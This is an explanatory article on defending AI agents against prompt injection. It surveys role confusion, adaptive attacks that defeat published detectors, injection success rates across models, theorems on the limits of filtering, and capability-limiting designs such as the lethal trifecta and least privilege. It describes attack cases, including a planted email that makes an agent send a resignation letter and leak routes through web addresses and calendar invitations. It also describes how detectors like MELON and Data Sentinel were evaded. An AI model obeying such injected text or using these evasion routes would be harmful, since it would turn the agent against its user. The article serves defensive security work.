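# Designing AI agent defenses on the assumption that every content detector can be evaded

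## Agents, prompt injection and what it means to assume detectors fail

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending email, browsing the web, running shell commands or moving money. To do its work, it reads text that strangers can write, such as incoming email and web pages. In indirect prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in that text, which can sometimes make the agent act against its user. A common defense is a content detector, a classifier or second model that examines text or behavior and labels it malicious or benign. But an attacker who studies a detector can often find wording that gets past it. Some security engineers therefore assume that every detector will fail and design agents to limit the damage when that happens.

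### How an agent runs

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, and the program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model as a sequence of tokens (integers that stand for pieces of text). The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

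The model doesn't access the disk or the network directly. It emits a request for ordinary code to carry out, so other code can refuse the request first. The weakness is in what the tool returns, which enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. A conventional program has separate interfaces for separate inputs, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that an agent keeps them all in a single memory with text separators between them.

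OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from the company's testing of its browser agent. A user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on the task, the agent opens an email that OpenAI's automated attacker planted in the inbox. It follows the email's instructions and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply.

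### Why the model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Developers try to mark which text counts as an instruction by giving each item in the prompt a role and ranking the roles by priority. According to *SoK*, a survey of injection techniques (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), vendors rank the platform's system prompt just below the model maker's own hard rules and the user's message in the middle, and they give no authority to web pages, retrieved documents or tool outputs. These rules describe how the model should behave, but nothing in the computation enforces them. The role markers enter the model as additional tokens, which the model learns during training to give weight.

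Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much weight models give to role markers. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in the open model gpt-oss-20b. The model's own reasoning scored 85% on the "reasoning" role with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in markers for user text. The score therefore depended on how the text sounded and hardly at all on the markers. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier found the least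 role confusion to 70% where it found the most.

Researchers can also measure the boundary between instructions and data by observing a model's outputs. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt and compares the outputs. A model with a sound boundary follows the inserted instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test's creators found that current models keep no usable separation and that neither prompting nor fine-tuning reliably produces one.

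Could a better model of the same kind close the gap? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it could not do so completely. Imagine a test that inspects one representation inside the model (a list of numbers standing for a piece of text in its context) and guesses whether trusted or untrusted text produced it. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible test has the error rate

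error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. With TV at 0.9, even the best test is wrong 5% of the time. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because a word has the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, where context has changed the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and cite published attacks as support. So the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It rules out a guarantee, under stated assumptions, but puts no floor under how rarely a good model might fail. It also exempts any design in which something external to the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

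### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Damianakis and Psounis split the model's input into a system prompt from the developer, a message from the user, and data such as documents and tool outputs. In direct injection the attacker's text arrives in the user's message, and in indirect injection it arrives in the data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a simple case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

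A jailbreak is different from a prompt injection, though people often confuse the terms, as the developer Simon Willison (2024) complained. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to get content the model would normally refuse to produce, while an injection overrides somebody's instructions. Some attacks are both, but making a company's support bot recommend a competitor is only an injection, and talking a model with no system prompt into a forbidden answer is only a jailbreak.

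The key question for an agent's designer is who the attacker is. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection, so in an indirect injection a defense can still rely on the user's typed request as a sound record of what they wanted.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with this confusion before in SQL, the language for querying databases. If a web application builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL, a visitor who types SQL syntax into a form can change the query and read or alter the whole database. Parameterized queries prevent this. The application first sends the query with placeholders for the values, and the database parses it and fixes its structure. The application then supplies the visitor's input, which the database treats as a value whatever it contains, so the defense doesn't depend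 on recognizing malicious input.

Narisetty and colleagues place buffer overflows and cross-site scripting in the same family, and conclude that "detection lost and structure won". Structural defenses were slow to take over. By David C's account, SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after a decade of breaches.

The fix for SQL injection does not carry over to prompt injection, because it depends on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser determine exactly where the command ends and the value begins. In English, the same sentence can be a command or a quotation, and, as David C points out, the model only predicts the next token. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) adds that models are useful because they can follow instructions in ordinary language, so developers cannot simply remove that ability.

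Agents also pose a difficulty that SQL never had, because they often need to take instructions from what they read. A coding agent should follow the setup notes in a project, for example, and many tools come with directions for their use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, observes that a system that separates instructions from data would still need a fixed rule for when it is safe to obey a new instruction.

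None of this proves that a fix is impossible. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists several research directions, including typed regions of the prompt and attention mechanisms that account for where text came from. The defensible claim is that models deployed today have no equivalent of the parameterized query. David C proposes thinking of the model instead as a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and consider not using a model where the remaining risk is too high.

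### Defenses inside and outside the text channel

Narisetty and colleagues call a defense in-band if it works on or inside the model and the text stream under attack. Delimiters and warnings in the prompt are in-band. Training is too, as when OpenAI retrains the Atlas model on the attacks that its automated attacker discovers. Detectors are also in-band, even when they run as separate programs, because their results depend on text that the attacker wrote, and a detector built on a language model is open to injection as well.

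An out-of-band defense is ordinary code that allows or denies an action under a fixed policy. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares it to the rules around a customer-service worker. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so a separate system limits the refunds a customer can receive, and that limit holds even if the customer deceives the worker.

### The design assumption

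Under this assumption, the attacker knows the system, including every defense in it, controls some of the untrusted content the agent will read, and can get any text past any content detector. The attacker does not control the user's request, the policy on tool calls, or the code that enforces that policy.

Once an agent has read untrusted content, the designer therefore has to treat every tool call it could make as one the attacker might have chosen. David C likewise measures the impact as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

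*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes closest to this position in print. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and instead trusts the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the code that checks each action. It also conjectures that defenses which rely on a model to separate instructions from data "will always be evaded by persistent attackers". Designers can reasonably assume evasion as long as they cannot show that this conjecture is false for their own detector, and adaptive attacks have already broken most of the published defenses that researchers tested against them. Other work assumes a weaker attacker. The attacker in Narisetty and colleagues' threat model knows the defense and optimizes against it, but still has to find the evasion. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker knows what kind of system prompt is in use, but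 not its wording.

The limits on the attacker are also assumptions that can fail. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request lets the stranger write part of it. Enforcement code can have bugs, and a policy can permit something it should forbid.

Even if every detector can be evaded, most real attacks may still be detected. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail, because safety training leads the model to refuse, though it also says that input classifiers do not usually catch the most developed ones. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of distinct submissions to two public injection competitions reached their goal. Detectors may well stop many ordinary attacks. Under the assumption, the argument that a system is safe cannot rely on detectors, but designers can still decide whether to run them.

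Vendors and practitioners have moved some way towards this view. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, urged defenders to constrain what an injected agent can do.

### Two rates and a benchmark

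Comparing designs requires both an attack success rate and a task success rate. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The task success rate is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's request, and it means little unless the tester reports whether the runs were under attack. Both are needed because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no tasks.

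Much of the evidence on agent defenses comes from one test environment, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated workplaces with working tools and invented emails, bank records and web pages. A user task is a request such as paying a bill from a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The attacker's text can appear at marked places in the environment. *AgentDojo* pairs every user task with every injection task from the same workplace, which gives 629 security cases from 97 user tasks.

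| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

After each run, ordinary code checks the agent's output and the state of the environment to see whether the bill is paid and whether the attacker has the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. They report task success without an attack ("benign utility"), task success under attack with no adversarial side effects ("utility under attack"), and the attack success rate.

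AgentDojo is still in use and has grown. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran it on 13 models from six providers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user and injection tasks, so two papers that report AgentDojo percentages may not have run the same cases. They may also have run different attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues intended other researchers to add new attacks aimed at each new defense. A team that runs only the attacks supplied with the software is using AgentDojo as a static benchmark, meaning a fixed set of attacks not adapted to the defense under test.

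## How detectors have fared against attackers who adapt to them

Researchers who adapt their attacks to a particular detector have usually beaten it, often within a few dozen tries. When an agent could do serious damage, this record justifies assuming that attackers will evade its detectors. It doesn't prove that every detector fails, and much of the evidence comes from small classifiers guarding models from 2025. Newer models resist prompt injection far better, though attackers still sometimes succeed against them.

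Tests with fixed attacks had already misled researchers in computer vision. During the 2010s they published many defenses against images altered to fool a classifier, and other researchers regularly broke the defenses with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. Carlini later took part in a similar exercise for language models.

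### Twelve defenses and the attacks on them

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, tailoring the attack to each one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

The 12 defenses fall into four families. Three defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content, and RPO adds wording that its developers optimized against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are stand-alone classifiers that look for injections. Data Sentinel and MELON also look for injections, by giving a model a task that the attacker presumably doesn't know about. These last six are content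 detectors, while the other six try to make the model itself resist attacks. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks.

All the attacks use the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the best attempts to propose new text. Nasr and colleagues automated this in three ways:

- The gradient method calculates from the model's internals which changes in wording should help. They used it only on RPO.
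- The reinforcement-learning method trains an attacking model by rewarding it for higher scores.
- The search method has a language model rewrite earlier attempts, up to a limit of 800 tries.

The researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work against each defense, and they checked the successful attacks by hand. They also ran a contest in which people attacked the defenses.

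Seven of the defenses can be used with the same underlying model, so they can be compared fairly directly. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo, and the median includes only cases where the search succeeded. Task success is measured on the whole benchmark, without attacks.

| Defense | Attack success, fixed attack | Attack success, adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Task success, no attack |
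|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The other defenses did no better. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. For MetaSecAlign, they had reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, and 98% of the time against RPO.

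The four filters raised the attacker's median number of tries from 13 to between 21 and 46, but an automated attacker can easily make that many. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also cut the agent's task success from 74% to 39%, and Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether it would still resist them if tuned to a practical rate of false alarms. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either.

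The filters missed many of the successful attacks because the text looked harmless. It often presented the attacker's goal as a routine step in the user's task, with no obvious attempt to override anything. Whether such a sentence is malicious depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and a classifier that reads the passage out of context has neither piece of information. A stricter classifier will also flag a lot of ordinary office email.

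Data Sentinel and MELON try to detect attacks by observing how untrusted text affects a model. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text, and flags the text if the model fails. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case and made the protected model perform a different task with over 80% accuracy.

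The detector MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the untrusted content, so MELON flags it. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON, because some of its attempts happened to trigger the harmful call only in the original run. It succeeded 95% of the time when given a full description of MELON.

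### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes and had 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. Competitors wrote text for the organizers' software to insert into a tool's output, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They did not know the models' real names or that a defense might be running. They still beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching, 69 against MELON and hundreds against the filters.

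Nasr and colleagues compared human competitors with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and at least one competitor succeeded on each of the 29. This comparison favors the competitors, because up to several hundred of them worked on each combination while the search ran once without restarting. Only three competitors attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

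However, most individual submissions failed. MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4% on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PromptGuard, the share rose on five of the six model configurations, for example from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to hijack, so the increase probably reflects who took on each challenge and how hard they tried. Each comparison also used only one user task and one attacker goal. In 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on a broader public contest, with 13 models and 41 scenarios.

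### How far these results carry over to real attacks

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker advantages that a stranger sending an email would lack. After each try against a filter, the attacker received the filter's verdict and confidence score, so it could tell when it was getting closer. A real attacker may never learn whether an email reached an agent.

That objection has limits. Model Armor is the only proprietary filter of the four, so an attacker could practice on private copies of the other three. The contest's competitors succeeded without confidence scores, although they could watch the agent work. The search also beat MELON most of the time, even though it had no information that MELON was in use.

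Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers generous computing power, because they wanted to learn whether each defense could fail and did not study how much an attack would cost. A 90% success rate therefore means that a well-equipped attacker with feedback can usually get past a defense, not that 90% of the malicious emails an agent receives will work.

The rates also can't be used to rank the 12 defenses, because the benchmarks, attack methods and definitions of success differ. Even within the table, 80 cases are too few to separate similar results, since a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate from the low 80s to the mid 90s. The success rate also depends on the underlying model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

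Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted content, because the attacks were bound to fail against such designs in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are therefore evidence against in-band defenses, but they don't show how well enforcement outside the model works.

A separate group, Zhan and colleagues (2025), had reached a similar result on a smaller scale a few months earlier. Their paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defenses on two types of agent. One defense used a language model to judge whether text contained an injection, and another used delimiters to separate tool outputs from the rest of the prompt. Adaptive attacks consistently succeeded more than half the time. Ordinary attacks succeeded less often than that, even against agents with no defense.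 This difference shows the strength of adaptive attacks and doesn't mean that the defenses made the agents weaker.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The security firm Gray Swan measured how often prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%, so they were not independent.

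The likely reason is that some cases are much harder than others. If each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of the cases and never in the other 37%, the expected success rates are 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Other mixtures would fit about as well, and a different kind of attack might succeed in the other 37%. But designers need results for many attempts, because a system with a few weak spots can have the same success rate for one attempt as a system that will eventually fail everywhere.

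Attackers can also learn from one attempt to the next. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack other language models in 21 scenarios. The attacking model could read earlier responses and change its approach, while the defending model started afresh each round. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

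Some of that increase would have happened without any learning. At 1% per round, 15 independent rounds would give a 14% chance of success, so we can't tell from the totals alone how much adaptation contributed. Other results from the benchmark are harder to explain by repetition. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, and the attacks had little textual similarity to those in existing benchmarks. A fixed test set would probably have missed many of them.

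The weak spots also differed between models. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Even with the wide margins of error (36–80% and 1–30%), an operator can't assume that the model with the lower overall rate is the better choice for a particular job.

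### What newer models have changed

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Attack success rates have fallen quickly, at least on the tests the developers chose.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
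| Claude Mythos Preview | Gray Swan's older benchmark | 0.1% | Near zero after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's system card. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, and extra safeguards only reduced that to 57.1%.

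The results for Mythos Preview come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on its system card. TechFeed reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had stopped using the older benchmark because Claude models did so well on it. Anthropic developed the replacement, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in the UK and US. The drop from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 therefore reflects a different test and fewer attempts as well as a real improvement. The rate fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which were evaluated on the same test.

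OpenAI published its figures in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* in October 2026. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, which is about one failure in every 35 indirect cases.

Better safeguards around a model can make a large difference against an attacker who adapts. Some of the best evidence is a test in which Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of web-browsing environments. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. But these are shares of individual attempts, so even at 1.4%, at least one attempt could have succeeded in many of the environments.

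The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a large improvement, but zero successes in 129 independent trials still allows a true rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. That calculation also treats the scenarios as a random sample of what attackers will try, whereas real attackers look for the cases a tester left out.

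A prepared collection of attacks may also have less variety than its size suggests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may hide one attack repeated many times. According to Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Anthropic hired a firm to test an automatic safety check in its coding agent, and the firm recorded no successful injections in 720 runs. A researcher then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of targeted attempts.

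PromptArmor's November 2026 benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses longer office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. The company is a security vendor with an interest in finding weaknesses, but even one working attack shows that a model can still fail.

Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on what the agent can do. If an operator's agents met 1,000 attacked situations like those in the newer benchmark, with 15 attempts in each, a 2.0% rate would mean about 20 successes. That may be tolerable for an agent that only summarizes news, but if the agent can move money or delete records, the operator would need another way to limit the damage.

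### Theorems on the limits of filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no efficient filter can stop every attacker. Their result concerns computing time, whereas Pant and colleagues' theorem concerned overlap between representations inside a model. It holds even when harmful and harmless prompts differ, because finding the difference would take the filter too long.

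Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about a filter that reads each prompt and either passes it to the model or rejects it. The filter must run significantly faster than the model, and it must accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could stop every harmful prompt by rejecting everything. They show that for any such filter, there is a model, and a way of generating harmful prompts for it, such that the filter can't distinguish those prompts from innocent ones.

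The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set and slow to solve. A standard example is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes, r is a random number and t sets the difficulty. Someone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut, so the person who sets the puzzle gets the answer quickly. Cryptographers believe that anyone else has to square the number t times, one after another, and that extra computers don't help. In the proof, the answer to the puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful instruction, and the random choices that go into an innocent-looking prompt conceal both. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the instruction, but the filter does not.

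The theorem's weakness is that it relies on a model built to search its prompts for hidden puzzles and act on what it finds, behavior that Ball and colleagues admit is contrived. They prove that such models can exist, but not that filters must fail for the models people use. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. The warning is fair, but a designer can't use it to estimate how often a particular filter will fail.

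The main theorem assumes that the filter runs faster than the model, so it would not apply if an operator used a second copy of the same model as the filter. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model raises the question of how to make the filter trustworthy. They also prove two results that cover any filter running in polynomial time, which roughly means any practical filter. In one, the attacker shares a secret key with the model, and in the other, the attacker uses the model's public key. These results need weaker cryptographic assumptions than the main theorem but a stranger situation, in which the model cooperates with the attacker.

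The theorems don't cover filters that can inspect the model's internals. They also don't cover inputs with very few possible values, such as a field that accepts only "yes" or "no", because the proof needs a large variety of innocent prompts, such as free-text emails, in which to hide the instruction.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's output. Even a filter that runs for longer than the model can fail to recognize a harmful answer. The proof assumes that whether an answer is harmful depends only on its effects in the world, and that neither the model nor the filter can check those effects in advance. Some of an agent's actions come close to meeting this assumption, such as writing a business plan whose damage appears months later. For other actions, ordinary code can check the relevant fact, such as which account will receive a payment.

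Ball and colleagues conclude from these results that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that judgment has to be part of the model itself. That conclusion applies to filters that must block harmful text and let harmless text through. A rule that stops an agent from sending any email outside the company blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones, so an attacker gains nothing by making a harmful message look innocent.

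## Choosing which data, tools and network access an agent gets

A ban on outside email is one example of capability removal, in which the designer takes away a tool, credential, data source or network route that an agent could otherwise use. Any injection that depends on the removed capability then fails, even if the model follows the injected instructions. But agents are useful because of what they can reach, so most removals also make the agent less useful.

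### Listing what an agent can reach

The designer begins with four lists: what the agent can read, who can write to those sources, which of its actions matter, and which routes can carry data out. Take an email assistant that can read the inbox, read and change the calendar, fetch web pages and send email. Anyone with the user's address can write to the inbox or send a calendar invitation, and anyone can publish a web page. The actions that matter most are sending email and changing the calendar.

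Designers can easily miss some of the ways an agent can send data out. Email is the obvious one, but fetching a web page also sends data, because the site's owner sees the requested address, which can contain text from the inbox. A calendar invitation sends text to its guests. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls the possible routes almost limitless and lists a link shown to the user as one, since clicking it sends the address to the site's owner.

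The designer then works out the most harm an attacker could do with this access if they chose every tool call. With the email assistant, an attacker could not only leak the mailbox but also forward the user's password-reset emails and use them to take over accounts that have no connection to the assistant.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules help designers spot dangerous combinations of access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of:

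- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this attack. Willison lists more than a dozen products that researchers had attacked this way since 2023, and says vendors usually responded by blocking the way data got out. A single tool can provide all three. GitHub's connector for agents could read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish pull requests.

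Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent "no more than two" of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three in a single session, without restarting with an empty context, should not run autonomously. It needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta says the rule is meant to avoid the most serious consequences of injection and to supplement other security principles.

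Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's addition of "change state", because the trifecta covers only data theft and an injected agent can also delete or alter things. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which originally marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

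Ayzenberg's reply keeps the rule intact, but it makes the result depend on what the designer counts as sensitive. Suppose an agent reads strangers' comments and publishes posts on a company's public account. The account holds no secrets, so a designer might say that the agent lacks [B], yet an attacker could use the agent to publish anything in the company's name. An agent with only untrusted input and private data can also cause harm, because injected instructions can make it give its user a false summary. Meta considers this kind of misinformation a less serious outcome and leaves it outside the rule.

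Considering only a single session can also be misleading. If an agent reads a hostile web page in one session and saves notes, it processes untrusted input when it reads those notes in a later session, even if it opens no web pages then.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that any injection that causes real harm must either send private data to an unauthorized destination or trigger a capability outside the agent's permissions. An agent that pays bills is a counterexample, because an attacker can change the recipient of a payment without doing either.

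### An email assistant, one removal at a time

The table shows what an attacker could do with the email assistant if the model obeyed an injection. The calendar tool can send invitations, and the "inbox" covers both new and old messages.

| Access removed | What an obeyed injection can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Send any email or appointment to the attacker; write to the user's contacts in the user's name; change or cancel meetings | Nothing |
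| Send | Leak email through a web address or an invitation; change or cancel meetings | Automatic replies, so the user has to send each draft |
| Web fetch | Leak email through a message or an invitation; write to contacts; change or cancel meetings | Answers that depend on a web page |
| Calendar | Leak email through a message or a web address; write to contacts | Scheduling and checks for clashes |
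| Inbox | Leak appointments through all three routes; write to people named in them; change or cancel meetings | Summaries, searches and replies, which are most of the assistant's purpose |
| Send, web fetch and changes to the calendar | Give the user a false summary, a misleading draft or a harmful link | Automatic replies, web lookups and scheduling |

No single removal prevents a leak, because each leaves at least one route out. Removing the inbox stops an attacker from getting in by email, but web pages and calendar invitations can still carry an injection. The last row does close the routes the agent can use by itself, as long as the program displaying its answers doesn't automatically load images from addresses the model chose.

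A designer can also restrict a tool instead of removing it. Meta suggests three versions of a similar assistant. One reads only email from trustworthy senders, one has no access to sensitive data, and one sends email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first fails if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account. In the third, an attacker can still make the assistant send false messages to colleagues, and a user can approve a harmful draft without reading it carefully.

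### Least privilege

The trifecta and the Rule of Two cover risky combinations of capabilities. Least privilege, a principle from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 work on computer security, is that a program should have only the permissions its job needs. It applies to each permission separately, so the email assistant should lose its permission to cancel meetings if nobody uses it, whatever else the assistant can do.

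*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tests this with agents running on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that lets a program use only the functions its operator has granted. The agents did AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks twice, first with permission to call every function and then with permission to call only those used in the benchmark's own solution to the task. The model saw the same list of functions both times, so only the permissions differed.

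| Measure | Every function | Only the functions the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 48% | 7% |
| Task success, no attack | 68% | 58% |
| Task success, under attack | 46% | 43% |

Alhindi describes the loss of task success as not statistically significant. But with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real loss, and a loss of ten percentage points would matter to users. Some tasks probably failed because the model tried to call a function it didn't need and the kernel blocked the call.

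The 7% figure also depends on gpt-4o-mini not always carrying out the attack. So Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted, which is closer to the assumption that any text can get past the defenses. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it could call every function. With the narrower permissions, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks, or 73%. The other 67 used only functions that the user's task required. In the tests with the real model, about half of the successful attacks used the payment function to send money to the attacker, because permission to make a payment doesn't restrict who receives it.

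These results are a best case because the permissions came from a known solution to each task. An operator usually has to grant access before knowing what the user will ask, so they will probably grant more than the task needs.

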